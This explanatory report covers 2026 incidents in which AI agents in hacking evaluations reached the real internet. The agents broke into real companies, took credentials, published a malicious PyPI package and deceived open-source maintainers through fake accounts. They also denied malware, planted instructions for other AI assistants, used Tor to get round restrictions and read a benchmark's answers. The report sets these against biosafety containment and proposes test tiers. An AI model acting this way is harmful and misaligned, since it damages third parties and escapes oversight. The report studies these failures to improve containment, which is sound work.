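
OpenAI argues that the safeguards on its products would have made a large difference. The case is strong for some of them, but not all of them would have been compatible with the test. For example, its classifiers would have flagged the agents' work as unsafe, but they would also have flagged honest attempts at ExploitGym.

A more practical option is to use the standing instructions and surrounding software from OpenAI's products, which tell a model to stay within its task. In preliminary experiments after the incident, they cut the rate at which models attacked systems outside the test by a factor of more than 100. But OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents. If the number of agents on the message board had fallen from 1,200 to about 12, there might have been no organised attack, though a single agent could still have found the way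 out and told the others.

OpenAI also has a reviewing model that checks risky actions before they happen. In OpenAI's experiments, this model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run examined. Another system reads models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct. OpenAI already used such monitoring on much of its training and internal coding, but not on these tests. It estimates that the version it deployed after the incident would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

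This kind of monitoring is the hardest safeguard to justify leaving out, because it doesn't have to make a model any less capable. However, the estimate is OpenAI's own and concerns a system that the company expanded after it knew what had gone wrong. An earlier alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it. OpenAI's staff had seen the message board in May and received alerts in June and early July, but the tests still resumed.

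OpenAI's running account, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, says the company first saw the intrusion mainly as a security problem but now attributes it to models adopting misaligned strategies (ones their developers did not want) to solve hard tasks. As of September, it was the most severe such case OpenAI had found. This explanation calls for changes to training and to the tests themselves, such as removing impossible tasks or rewarding an agent for reporting one, as well as stronger sandboxes. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) also doubt that better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

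## What happened in tests that were left open to the internet?

Two days after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic began searching the records of its own hacking tests for runs that had reached the internet. It found some, and within two weeks OpenAI, Meta and AISI had also disclosed tests in which agents acted against outsiders. All of these agents could get online without exploiting a flaw in a sandbox. Internet access was open by mistake in tests run with the evaluator Irregular and on purpose at AISI.

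### An offline test that was online

Anthropic ran capture-the-flag exercises in an environment provided by Irregular, a Tel Aviv security company that builds simulated networks for testing models. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they could get online. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies, which neither noticed until late July.

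The prompts also set no limits on where a model could look for the flag. The models ran without Anthropic's usual classifiers and monitoring, but they were not helpful-only versions.

Anthropic started its review on July 23 and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. The review covered 141,006 runs in which a model could have got online. By July 24, Anthropic had found six runs, across three incidents, in which a model broke into the systems of real organisations. On July 27 it notified Irregular and tried to contact the three organisations. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything.

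### A fictional company with a real domain

For one exercise, Irregular invented a company whose name matched a real domain. Irregular normally checks for this, but it missed the domain, which was little known.

Four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company. In the run Anthropic later studied most closely, the agent took about 1,800 actions against the simulated target without finding the flag. It then searched more widely for anything belonging to the company and found the real company's website. It downloaded users' email addresses, read chat histories and deleted a user's account. It stopped only when the site's server no longer responded. The four runs also took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In July, Anthropic considered this the most serious harm it had found.

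Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but this never led it to stop. In the run Anthropic studied, it assumed the site was part of the exercise because the name matched and the exercise network could reach it.

Anthropic replayed parts of this run with small changes. A record showing that the company had existed for years made almost no difference. A notice on the site that access was not permitted cut the rate at which the model acted against the site from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining actions were reading rather than tampering. A firm note from the operator stopped this behavior completely. So a clear statement of scope would probably have prevented most of the harm in this case.

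### A malicious package, public for an hour

Claude Mythos 5's target was a different fictional company. The model found a file with instructions for the company's new developers to install a certain package from PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software. The package did not exist, so anyone who registered its name could decide what code the developers would run. Mythos 5 set out to register the name. Anthropic thinks this may have been the intended solution, and it would have harmed nobody on a sealed network.

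On the real internet, the agent needed an email address to register with PyPI, and it needed a phone number to get one. It looked for a free number, then tried to get money for one by using payment credentials and searching for cryptocurrency. When that failed, it found a disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked. It published the malicious package about 1,400 actions into the run.

PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but by then it had run on 15 real systems. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them. One company's scanner leaked its credentials, which the agent used to enter the company's live database. The agent had no prior information that this company existed. Anyone could have installed the package during that hour, so the quick removal may well have spared some ordinary users.

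Early in the run, Mythos 5 reasoned that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the system clocks showed the year 2026. When the scanners installed the package, Mythos 5 took them for scripted actors. In Anthropic's replays, hints that the internet was real had little effect on the model's behavior. Only a blunt statement that the host was on the public internet reliably stopped it from uploading the package by the original route.

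### A search of 9,000 targets

The third incident involved an unreleased research model that Anthropic rates as roughly equal to Mythos 5. Partway through the exercise, the target machine shut down because Irregular's environment ran it for only 24 hours. The agent searched the internet for its target and scanned roughly 9,000 other machines. It concluded that the machines it found near the original target belonged to other contestants, and broke into one company's application with well-known techniques, such as reading credentials from an exposed debug page. It then downloaded files and installed a script for controlling the machine remotely.

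Later, the model noticed a real company's name, concluded that the company had nothing to do with the exercise, and stopped. In July, Anthropic was cautiously encouraged that this model, the newest of the three, was the only one to stop on its own. But in Anthropic's later replays from the same point, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts. Although Anthropic notes that the model might be more likely to stop over a longer run, the original outcome looks more like luck than reliable behavior.

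In a different replay, Anthropic told the model that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model then gave up every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. The same option might have helped with ExploitGym's impossible tasks.

### The run that the first search missed

A fourth incident came to light in August, while Anthropic was assembling records to share with METR. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's machine, also from Irregular's environment.

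The agent had accidentally cut off its own target by giving it a network address that conflicted with another machine's. It recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to end it, but an error in Anthropic's testing software stopped the command from working. The agent tried to give up seven more times. It also explored its surroundings, got online and found a password in a file on the third party's machine. It used the password to gain administrator access and read one person's private information. The run ended when its budget ran out.

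This brought the total to four incidents and seven runs. The first search had missed the January run because it covered only runs that Anthropic thought could have reached the internet. The testers' own list of connected tests is a poor starting point for finding open paths. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. An automated first pass picked out 9.2 million for a model to review. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

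In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September, it had concluded that the models had read the evidence in a biased way and pursued the task recklessly. It still believes that none of this would have happened in a properly isolated environment. These explanations are compatible, since the open connection let the agents reach real companies and their own conduct turned that access into break-ins.

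### One environment, three developers

On July 29, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also got online. According to OpenAI, a model used a basic vulnerability to break into a real website whose domain matched a fictional target's name, then found and used credentials for the same site. OpenAI, too, had told its models that they had no internet access.

Meta confirmed a similar case in early August. According to Fortune (2026), Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model had exploited a vulnerability in another company's systems after Irregular inadvertently gave it internet access. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites an unnamed source who said the model had also changed that company's internal systems. Meta had not confirmed this or released a full report when ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration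 and evidence* compared the summer's cases. In its statement, Meta attributed the error to Irregular, but Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) sent a letter that also questioned Meta's governance, including how it authorises tests with reduced safeguards.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces all these disclosures to one issue in a single test scenario. It reports that models from several customers attacked the domain with the matching name. They probably all attacked the same company, so there may be fewer victims than disclosures. Opus 4.7 found user accounts on the site with names like "ctf", and Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left them there.

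Anthropic's first three incidents came from three different scenarios, and the January run came from another challenge. The matching name played no part in the incidents with the PyPI package and the search of 9,000 targets. A better check on names would have prevented only one of the four incidents, but all four involved an internet connection.

Irregular gives some reasons why nobody noticed the incidents sooner. It typically has two or three days to run thousands of simulations before a model's release. The incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. Ordinary monitoring tools also raise alarms throughout a hacking test, because the agent is supposed to be attacking something. These obstacles make it hard to spot a bad action in the logs, but a tester can check whether a machine is online without reading the logs.

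### Access that AISI granted on purpose

Irregular argues that some tests need controlled internet access because real attackers can use the internet. For the July test described earlier, AISI had similarly left the internet open so that agents could download tools. It ran a hacking challenge 122 times, using seven models and two cyber ranges.

On the morning of July 28, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's records within minutes and found that it had proposed malicious code to a real software project. They ended every run and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alert.

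AISI then reviewed all 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of them. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run. Most of the 19 were part of a single long effort by one Mythos 5 agent.

Willison (2026) reproduces AISI's timeline of that effort, which lasted 34.5 hours. The agent searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for words connected with the exercise. It found a project that it mistook for part of the exercise and submitted malicious code presented as a fix for a crash. It created a second account to support the change and emailed both project maintainers under false names. It also hid instructions in a bug report for other people's AI coding assistants to follow.

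A suspicious member of the public ran some of the code in a sandbox, and the agent briefly had access to it. When somebody warned publicly that the code contained malware, the agent denied it. The agent then used its second account to back up the denial, timing the comment to look like independent feedback. A maintainer rejected the code anyway. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

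The open internet also connected otherwise separate runs. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts and files. GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. An agent with internet access can use almost any public page as a message board, whereas OpenAI's agents had needed a shared package service.

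AISI shut down the test within an hour of the alert, but the unsanctioned activity had begun on July 25. The agent triggered the alert only because it used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. If it had used an ordinary connection throughout, AISI might have learned of the attack from GitHub or the maintainer, or much later from its own records.

### Would clearer instructions have been enough?

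AISI had told the agents which simulated networks they could attack and named several systems as out of scope. It had not told them what they were allowed to do on the internet, because it had not previously been clear that models with safety training needed such an instruction. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that the challenge had no permitted solution. The mistake does not fully explain the misbehavior, since agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

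Two sets of replays suggest that an instruction would have helped, but not reliably. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated AISI's incident with simulated responses in place of the internet. They edited the summary that the model relied on to remember its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in three of 25 samples.

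A note in a summary may carry less weight than an instruction from the user, as Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge. But Anthropic tested a user's instruction in the PyPI case, reminding Mythos 5 that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% when it came three turns earlier. AISI's and Anthropic's runs lasted hundreds or thousands of actions, so an instruction given at the start would have had a long time to lose its effect. Opus 4.7 responded much more to being told that it lacked permission, so testers can't assume that wording that restrained one model will restrain the next.

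AISI already had finer controls on internet access in its other tests. It had accepted the risk of open access here when models were weaker, and admits it did not revisit the decision quickly enough. It has since begun checking older tests too. When iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, AISI had scanned about 40,000 past run records for similar behaviour.

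### An answer key on an allowed site

Blocking most websites does not necessarily stop a model from misusing the ones left open. Frontier Security, an American testing firm, gave a hacking benchmark to Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. The firm blocked most websites but allowed GitHub, which it needed to maintain software packages. The model probed its network and found that it could reach GitHub. *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark* (Paganini, 2026) describes how the model then copied the benchmark's public files and read the solutions instead of solving the challenge.

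Nobody outside the test was harmed, but the score no longer measured hacking ability. ComplexDiscovery treats this as a failure of the benchmark's integrity and of egress control rather than of containment. That fairly describes the harm, but the same gap could have had worse consequences. Mythos 5 attacked the software project through GitHub, so testers who allow access to the whole site may also allow similar attacks. Besides a list of permitted sites, testers need controls on what an agent can do on those sites.

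### The incidents compared

Disclosures since September have mostly added to what was known about these cases. The main new incident is Anthropic's January run, and the main new evidence comes from the replays by Anthropic and AISI. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) catalogues 199 incidents involving AI agents, 30 of them in vendors' evaluation environments. Its criteria are broader than those used here, so some of the 30 may not be escapes, but the table below is probably incomplete.

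METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents and AISI's. Anthropic's agreement gives METR access to staff and to records from outside the period of the incidents for an initial eight weeks, which the two can extend. AISI was still sharing its records in November. METR's published list of updates included neither review that month, but this is only weak evidence that the reviews were unfinished, because the list also omits METR's August study of the Hugging Face attack.

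The incidents in Irregular's environment went unnoticed the longest, in one case for about seven months. Anthropic found them only after OpenAI's announcement prompted it to look. All dates in the table are from 2026.

| Test | Route | First action | Detected | Detected by | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ExploitGym runs | Breakout | July 9, against a program on Modal | By July 13 | Hugging Face | Agents copied private code and data and took credentials |
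| Early Opus 4.6, Irregular's environment | Open path | January | August | Anthropic | Administrator access to a third party's machine; one person's private information read |
| Opus 4.7, Irregular's environment | Open path | April or later | July 24 | Anthropic | Credentials and user data taken; an account deleted |
| Mythos 5, Irregular's environment | Open path | April or later | July 24 | Anthropic | Malicious code ran on 15 systems; access to a security company's database |
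| Anthropic's research model, Irregular's environment | Open path | April or later | July 24 | Anthropic | Break-in at one company; files downloaded |
| OpenAI models, Irregular's environment | Open path | Not published | By July 29 | Irregular | Break-in at a real website, probably the one Opus 4.7 attacked |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, Irregular's environment | Open path | Not published | By August 5 | Not published | Break-in at one company; reported changes to its systems unconfirmed |
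| AISI's cyber ranges, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Out-of-scope use | July 25 | July 28 | AISI's security team | Attempts to deceive real people; brief access to a stranger's sandbox; no lasting harm found |
| Frontier Security's test of Kimi K3 | Out-of-scope use | Not published | By August 8 | Frontier Security | None outside the test; invalid score |

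## How strict should containment be for each kind of test?

OpenAI, Irregular and AISI each decided for themselves how tightly to contain the tests that went wrong in 2026. For decades, laboratories have had published manuals to guide this decision. The manuals set out tiers of precautions, but a site in the strictest tier can still leak, as one did in Britain in 2007.

### What each biosafety level adds

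The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the NIH publish the standard American manual, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*. It divides the precautions at each biosafety level into working practices, safety equipment and building features. Each level adds precautions to those of the level below.

| Level | Practices | Equipment | Building |
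|---|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Wash hands, keep food out, disinfect benches | Lab coats, with gloves and eye protection as needed | A door, a sink, surfaces that are easy to clean |
| BSL-2 | Restrict access, train staff on the specific pathogens, take extra care with needles | Safety cabinet for work that may splash or release droplets | Self-closing doors, an eyewash, a means of decontaminating waste |
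| BSL-3 | Decontaminate all waste, and clothing before it goes to the laundry | Cabinet for all open work with the pathogen, respirators where needed | Two sets of doors, inward airflow, no recirculated exhaust air, yearly tests |
| BSL-4 | Change clothes on the way in, shower on the way out, decontaminate everything that leaves | Closed cabinets with built-in gloves, or suits with their own air supply | Separate building or sealed zone, filtered air, treatment of all liquid waste |

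The three kinds of precaution back each other up. If a technician drops a flask outside the cabinet in a BSL-3 room, for example, the inward airflow should keep the droplets out of the corridor. Containment at BSL-4 also covers the drains, so the laboratory has to treat its liquid waste before it reaches the sewer and regularly test that the treatment kills the pathogen.

### Why WHO moved away from fixed levels

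Health authorities also sort pathogens into four groups. HSE's *Foot and Mouth outbreak in Surrey* (2007) sets out the British version, in which a group 3 pathogen can cause severe disease but usually has an effective treatment or preventive. A group 4 pathogen is likely to spread and usually has neither. Laboratories were conventionally matched to pathogens by number, so a group 3 pathogen went into a BSL-3 laboratory.

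But people do very different things with the same pathogen. Growing a flask of concentrated virus is far more dangerous than testing a swab for traces of it. The World Health Organization (WHO) points out that during the COVID-19 pandemic, people ran rapid tests outside laboratories, while those who grew the live virus needed much stricter precautions. A country that chose its precautions based only on the pathogen might have built expensive laboratories for work that didn't need them, or delayed testing.

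WHO's *Laboratory biosafety manual, 4th edition* therefore starts from an assessment of the particular work. Staff gather information, evaluate the risks, develop a strategy, choose precautions and later review them. All laboratories meet a set of core requirements. Whether they add "heightened" or "maximum" measures depends on the risk assessment and the nature of the work, according to the *Summary of Changes to the World Health Organization Laboratory Biosafety Manual* from ABSA International, the biosafety profession's association.

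The American manual kept its four levels, but the difference is smaller than it looks because one organism can belong at different levels depending on the procedure, volume and concentration. CDC calls "protocol-driven risk assessment" the manual's core principle, and the trade magazine Lab Manager describes a biosafety level as the conclusion of such an assessment.

Fixed levels are easier for an outsider to check. An inspector can see whether a room has two sets of doors, but would find it much harder to tell whether a risk assessment understated the danger, especially if the assessor wanted the work to go ahead. A sensible scheme for AI tests would probably need a short list of standard tiers and a risk assessment of each test to choose its tier.

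### Two users of one drain at Pirbright

On August 3, 2007, tests confirmed foot-and-mouth disease in cattle on a farm in Surrey, southern England. The only two facilities in the country licensed to handle the live virus shared a site at Pirbright, a few kilometres away. They were the Institute for Animal Health (IAH), a publicly funded research laboratory, and Merial, a company that made vaccines on land it leased from IAH.

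British rules for animal pathogens put the virus in Category 4, their strictest, because it spreads easily and an outbreak is very costly to farmers. It would rank low in a scheme based on human disease, since it does not normally infect people.

That July, IAH was using small amounts of the outbreak strain in safety cabinets, while its neighbour Merial grew two batches of 6,000 litres each. Spratt (2007), in *Independent Review of the safety of UK facilities handling foot-and-mouth disease virus*, traced what happened to Merial's waste. Workers spun each batch to remove the semi-solid debris of the cells in which the virus had grown, treated the debris with citric acid, and released it into a sump. Pumps sent it uphill to a manhole, and it then ran downhill through pipes shared with IAH to a treatment plant. There, caustic soda killed any remaining virus over 24 hours before the liquid entered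 the sewer.

Nobody had tested how well citric acid worked on this debris, and organic matter can protect a virus from disinfectant. Merial's site director thought up to 10% of the virus might stay in the debris. Spratt calculated that if the acid destroyed 99.99% of that, about a billion infectious units from the two batches would still have entered the pipe. Destroying 99.99% would have been more than enough for IAH's small experiments.

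The site's safety therefore depended on the pipes between Merial and the treatment plant. Defra, the government department that licensed the site, knew that the pipes might contain live virus and officially counted them as part of the Category 4 containment. But some of them were about 50 years old. A survey after the outbreak found displaced joints, corrosion and tree roots growing through, and the worst section carried Merial's waste. The surveyors noted that none of this would be a major concern in a standard drainage system, but the pipes were inadequate as a barrier against a live virus.

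IAH, Merial, Defra and the research council that funded IAH had been exchanging letters about replacing the pipes since 2003. They could not agree on the cost, the specification or how much of the pipe was Merial's responsibility, and plans to redevelop the whole site kept changing what they had to decide. They also disagreed about the danger without realising it. Merial's director considered it very likely that live virus was entering the drain. IAH ran the drain, but its biological safety officer did not know that Merial thought this.

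Merial may not have broken its rules. Its licence required chemical treatment that made the virus non-infectious, but in 2004 Defra wrote to tell the company that its treated waste still counted as potentially contaminated until it had been through IAH's plant. According to Farmers Weekly's *Foot and mouth disease outbreak reports published* (2007), the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, found that Merial had met its duty to pre-treat waste. The pipe between the two organisations leaked, yet each could believe it had done its part.

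### From the drain to the farms

Very heavy rain around July 20 may have raised the water table and carried virus from the soil around the pipes to the surface, or it may have made a manhole overflow. Meanwhile, builders were digging and driving heavy vehicles over the same ground. Cameras recorded about 1,000 vehicle movements on and off the IAH site during the period when the cattle were probably infected. On July 20 and 25, lorries carrying uncovered soil from Pirbright used the lane from which the farmer reached his cattle. HSE concluded that contaminated vehicles probably carried the virus to the farm.

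The evidence for this route is circumstantial. Investigators had not found the virus in the waste or the soil, and no lorry is known to have entered the farm. The outbreak virus differed from Merial's stock at five genetic positions and from IAH's at six, and that gap is too small to show which stock it came from. The pipes had also probably leaked for months or years without causing an outbreak, so the theory needs the rain and the building work to explain the timing.

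The drain is a much better explanation than the main alternative, escape through the air, because investigators found defects in the drain. On July 23, the wind blew towards the farms for about 14 hours while Merial was spinning a batch. But HSE found no fault in the filters or air pressure of either laboratory, and several independent safeguards would have had to fail at once for the virus to escape by air.

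The disease reached a second farm within days. The government declared the outbreak over on September 8, but another case appeared three days later. *Foot and Mouth Disease 2007* (Anderson, 2008) counts eight infected premises, the last of them on September 30. Genetic sequencing showed that the later cases descended from the earlier ones rather than from a new leak. The Scientist's *New UK animal disease lab?* reports that the resulting export ban cost the livestock industry an estimated $200 million.

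Merial got its licence back on November 6, on condition of improvements to the drains. Within two weeks, a faulty valve at its plant again released live virus into the drainage system, but this time the drains contained it. IAH told Anderson's review that it had not known Merial was producing vaccine again, so the improved drains had worked even though the two neighbours were still not communicating properly.

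### Waste and shared services belong inside the boundary

In Lanzhou in 2019, brucellosis bacteria escaped from a vaccine factory in its exhaust air. According to the city's health commission, the factory used expired disinfectant from July 24 to August 20 while making an animal vaccine, and so failed to sterilise the exhaust from its fermentation tanks. The wind carried droplets containing live bacteria to a nearby veterinary research institute, where the first infections were found in November. More than 10,000 people eventually tested positive, and they had no reason to think they were near a laboratory hazard.

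Both sites handled pathogens in industrial quantities and released waste assuming that a chemical had made it safe. Process Engineering's *Foot & Mouth outbreak linked to process failings* quotes Keith Plumb, a chemical engineer, who argued that the virus should be destroyed in the building where people handle it. IAH already used heat to do this with liquid waste from its newer animal unit. If that isn't possible, everything the waste passes through before a proven treatment needs the same protection as the laboratory.

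In an AI test, the equivalent of the drain is anything that carries the agent's output or serves its requests. OpenAI's shared package service is the clearest example, but log stores, web caches, the scorer and the servers that run the model also count. If a tester draws the boundary around the container, all of these are outside it.

A shared service also has to meet the standard that its most dangerous user requires. OpenAI's package service supported many kinds of work, from filling in spreadsheets to breaking into software. It might have been safe enough for ordinary training tasks, as the Pirbright drain was for IAH's small experiments.

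Scale matters in AI tests much as it did at Merial. More than 99.99% of the runs Anthropic reviewed caused no harm like the six break-ins it found in July. A barrier or model that is 99.99% reliable may be good enough for a dozen runs but not for a hundred thousand.

### What the existing AI schemes govern

Some developers and researchers have already borrowed the idea of levels. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy introduced AI Safety Levels in 2023, loosely modelled on biosafety levels. These levels grade the model, and once its abilities pass a threshold, Anthropic has to protect the weights more strongly and add safeguards before release. For instance, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 at the third level in May 2025, it tightened its defences against theft of the weights and added filters to block help with weapons of mass destruction. It has since revised the policy, and its system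 cards now report on thresholds such as CB-1 and CB-2.

These rules were designed for models the company is storing or releasing, so they don't settle how to contain a test run with the filters switched off. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that a company-wide push in the spring to improve security had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

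RAND, an American research institute, proposed five security levels for model weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Each level is defined by the attacker it should withstand, from amateurs at the lowest to the most capable states' top-priority operations at the highest. The levels are useful for rating defences against thieves, including dishonest employees. But a developer could protect its weights at the highest level and still give an agent an open connection to the internet, because the agent's commands run outside the system that holds the weights.

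AISI's guidelines deal with the test itself and grade tools, host and network separately. AISI expects the test's technical leads and a senior person responsible for the test to choose the right combination case by case. For high-risk tests, it offers virtual machines, which imitate a whole computer and are harder to break out of than containers.

It makes sense to rate these separately, because strength in one doesn't imply strength in the others. AISI's July test ran in virtual machines, but no agent tried to break out of them because the network was open and they didn't need to. Internet access used to be standard for AISI's cyber tests, but staff must now justify it for each test.

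Since the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI has redesigned its research systems on the assumption that any single part may fail. High-risk code must run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network control, one at the sandbox and one for the whole cluster. The new rules ban both direct internet access and "transitive" access, in which an agent gets online through another service. Neither an agent nor a service it has taken over should be able to change the network rules. If an alert suggests misconduct, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

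High-risk tests at OpenAI may still use a service that supplies cached web material, and other research can get permission to fetch live pages through the same service. This recreates part of the Pirbright problem, because an agent that took over the service might gain the live connection meant for the other research. OpenAI's separate firewalls and intrusion detection should make that much harder than it was in July, but two separate services would be safer.

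Anthropic's new, narrower rules cover outside partners that run hacking tests on its models with reduced safeguards, and Anthropic also follows them internally. By default, the sandbox has no internet access and can connect only to the model, with the access keys kept outside the sandbox. Partners must check this setup before every evaluation, tell the model what it may and may not touch, and use a live monitor that ends any run that goes out of scope. If a test of an unreleased model needs the internet, Anthropic and the partner first work out whether they can reliably detect and stop misconduct.

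There is now a fair amount of agreement on how to contain a dangerous hacking test, but much less on which tests need that level of containment. AISI's guidelines come closest to an answer, though like WHO's manual they rely heavily on the judgement of the people in charge.

### An illustrative set of four tiers

The tiers below are a synthesis of these schemes and of biosafety practice, for illustration only. No developer or government has adopted them. Every test starts at Tier 1 and moves up one tier for each of these conditions that applies:

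- The testers have removed or weakened the model's safeguards.
- The model has tools that run code or act on other systems.
- The model's expected ability is near a dangerous threshold, beyond that of any model tested safely in the same set-up, or unknown.

A test with access to the live internet goes straight to Tier 4.

| Tier | Typical test | Isolation | Monitoring | Stop rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
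| 1 | Public model with safeguards on, written answers only | Ordinary account security | Keep logs and read a sample | Stop at the time or cost limit |
| 2 | Public model with safeguards on, writing code | Container with no network; encrypt any dangerous text and name its readers | Software scans every run within a day | End the run at any unexpected connection, then check similar runs |
| 3 | Well-understood model with safeguards off, hacking a simulated network | Virtual machine inside a second boundary; connection to the model only; no services shared with lower tiers | Live monitor of reasoning, commands and traffic; staff on call | Monitor ends a run that leaves its scope; staff pause the test unless they can clear the alert within 30 minutes |
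| 4 | New model with safeguards off, hacking a simulated network; any test on the live internet | Dedicated machines; two barriers under separate control; separate services for each run; a filter on every outside request | As Tier 3, plus a check on risky actions before they happen and staff on shift | Any crossing of the boundary stops all runs; so does an unanswered alert; someone outside the team approves the restart |

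The scoring is crude because it gives command-line access the same weight as the loss of every safeguard and ignores the number of runs. The arithmetic at Merial suggests that a very large test deserves a higher tier. The assigned tier works best as a minimum. An assessment of the particular test could raise it freely, but lowering it would require a written reason that someone else can examine.

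Tier 4 would also be slow and expensive. Evaluators such as Irregular already work to tight deadlines before a release, and duplicating every service for every run would take up some of their time. If too many harmless tests were assigned to Tier 4, testers would have a strong incentive to bypass it.

### A biology question set and a hacking test

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model can help someone make a biological weapon. The developer gives a helpful-only version several hundred written questions and no tools. The safeguards are off and the model's ability is unknown, so the test belongs in Tier 3.

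The danger here comes from the text rather than any commands, so Tier 3 isolation has to cover every place the answers are sent or stored. They pass from the model's servers to the tester's log, then to a second model that grades them, and perhaps to an expert who checks the grades on a laptop. If the grading model runs on another company's servers, that company receives unusually good advice on weapons. The tester could grade on its own machines, keep the answers apart from ordinary test logs and delete what it no longer needs. The live monitor can be simple, since it mainly needs to track who opens the files and whether anyone copies them.

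Adding a web search tool would move the test to Tier 4, because search queries could reveal the secret questions to an outside company and the model might send requests that do more than search. The tester could avoid this by replacing the live web with a stored collection of pages, so that the tool could not reach anyone outside.

A hacking test like ExploitGym on an unreleased model meets all three conditions and starts in Tier 4. The testers would copy the necessary software packages into each run beforehand. An agent might still take over its local package store, but the store would have no connection to the internet or to other agents. Some runs would fail because they needed a package nobody had foreseen, so the measured ability would be slightly too low. Whether a test should ever accept more danger to be more realistic is a separate decision.

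The stop rule might have mattered even more than the isolation. OpenAI says its on-call staff traced the alert of June 27 to agents that were using the package service as a message board and as a way into the network. The staff then let the ExploitGym run continue. Because the alert was true, Tier 3 or 4 rules would have required them to stop the run then, two weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.

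The tier alone would have made little difference to the tests in Irregular's environment unless someone had also checked that the network was closed. Irregular and Anthropic already thought the tests were sealed, and a Tier 4 label on a sandbox with an open connection would only have added to their confidence.

### Choosing a tier before anyone knows the ability

These tiers depend partly on the model's ability, which is often what the test is meant to measure. Laboratories have a similar problem with genetically modified organisms. Under American guidelines, researchers start with the risk group of the unmodified parent and then consider how the changes might make the organism more dangerous. A tester can likewise assume that a new model is at least as capable as its developer's strongest earlier model, and add a margin for any improvements.

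Training records can help set that margin. The records for OpenAI's research model contained signs of its growing misconduct, but OpenAI found them only after the attack. If OpenAI had checked the records before the test, it would have had good reason to put the model in the highest tier, whatever its score on earlier hacking tests.

It is safer to start with strict containment and relax it later than to do the reverse. The first runs could use a few agents, short time limits and Tier 4 precautions, with staff reading every record. If the agents stay within their task, the testers could allow more agents and longer runs, and later move the model to Tier 3. But a low score alone should not justify the move, because better software around the same model can reveal abilities that a first test missed, as it did with GPT-4 Turbo. The testers would also need some evidence of how the model behaves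 when it gets stuck.

The rating has to apply to a particular combination of model and test. A model that has safely completed hour-long runs may behave differently with ten times the reasoning budget. In the ExploitGym runs, more reasoning was associated with more misconduct, and OpenAI let some of those agents reason far more than its public products allow. New tools or a shared memory would also call for a new assessment.

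Ratings should expire as well. AISI's decision to allow open internet access made sense for weaker models but stayed in place for stronger ones. A simple rule would be to cancel a test's rating whenever a new model enters the test, so that somebody has to decide again before the first run can start.

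## How can a tester know that the isolation works?

A containment tier protects nobody if one of its barriers is missing, and testers can believe for months that a missing barrier is in place, as Anthropic and Irregular did. Laboratories have made a similar mistake when inactivating pathogens. The safety of everyone who later handles a sample depends on how well someone checked that the pathogen was dead. In Beijing in 2004, it seems nobody checked. At CDC in 2014, and for years at an Army laboratory in Utah, staff did check, but their tests missed live anthrax.

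### Beijing: no test at all

The SARS infections in Beijing probably began with virus that staff thought they had killed. Workers at the National Institute of Virology treated live virus with two detergents for 30 minutes on ice, inside a BSL-3 laboratory. Staff then used the treated virus several times in a general laboratory that mainly studied diarrhoea viruses. Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2006), in *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome*, report that nobody had evaluated the method's effectiveness or tested each batch.

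Because there was no test to catch the error, no one discovered it until people fell ill. A postgraduate student from the general laboratory developed a fever on March 25. She infected her mother, who died, and a nurse, who infected three relatives and two patients in her ward. The nurse's doctors suspected tuberculosis at one point, and a blood test did not point to SARS until April 21. By then, a second researcher from the same laboratory had fallen ill. Officials quarantined 747 people in Beijing and 115 in Anhui, the student's home province.

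Investigators later found SARS antibodies in two more of the laboratory's workers, who had been ill in early February, bringing the total to eleven cases. If anyone had tested the two when they were ill, the institute might have found the problem seven weeks before the student fell ill.

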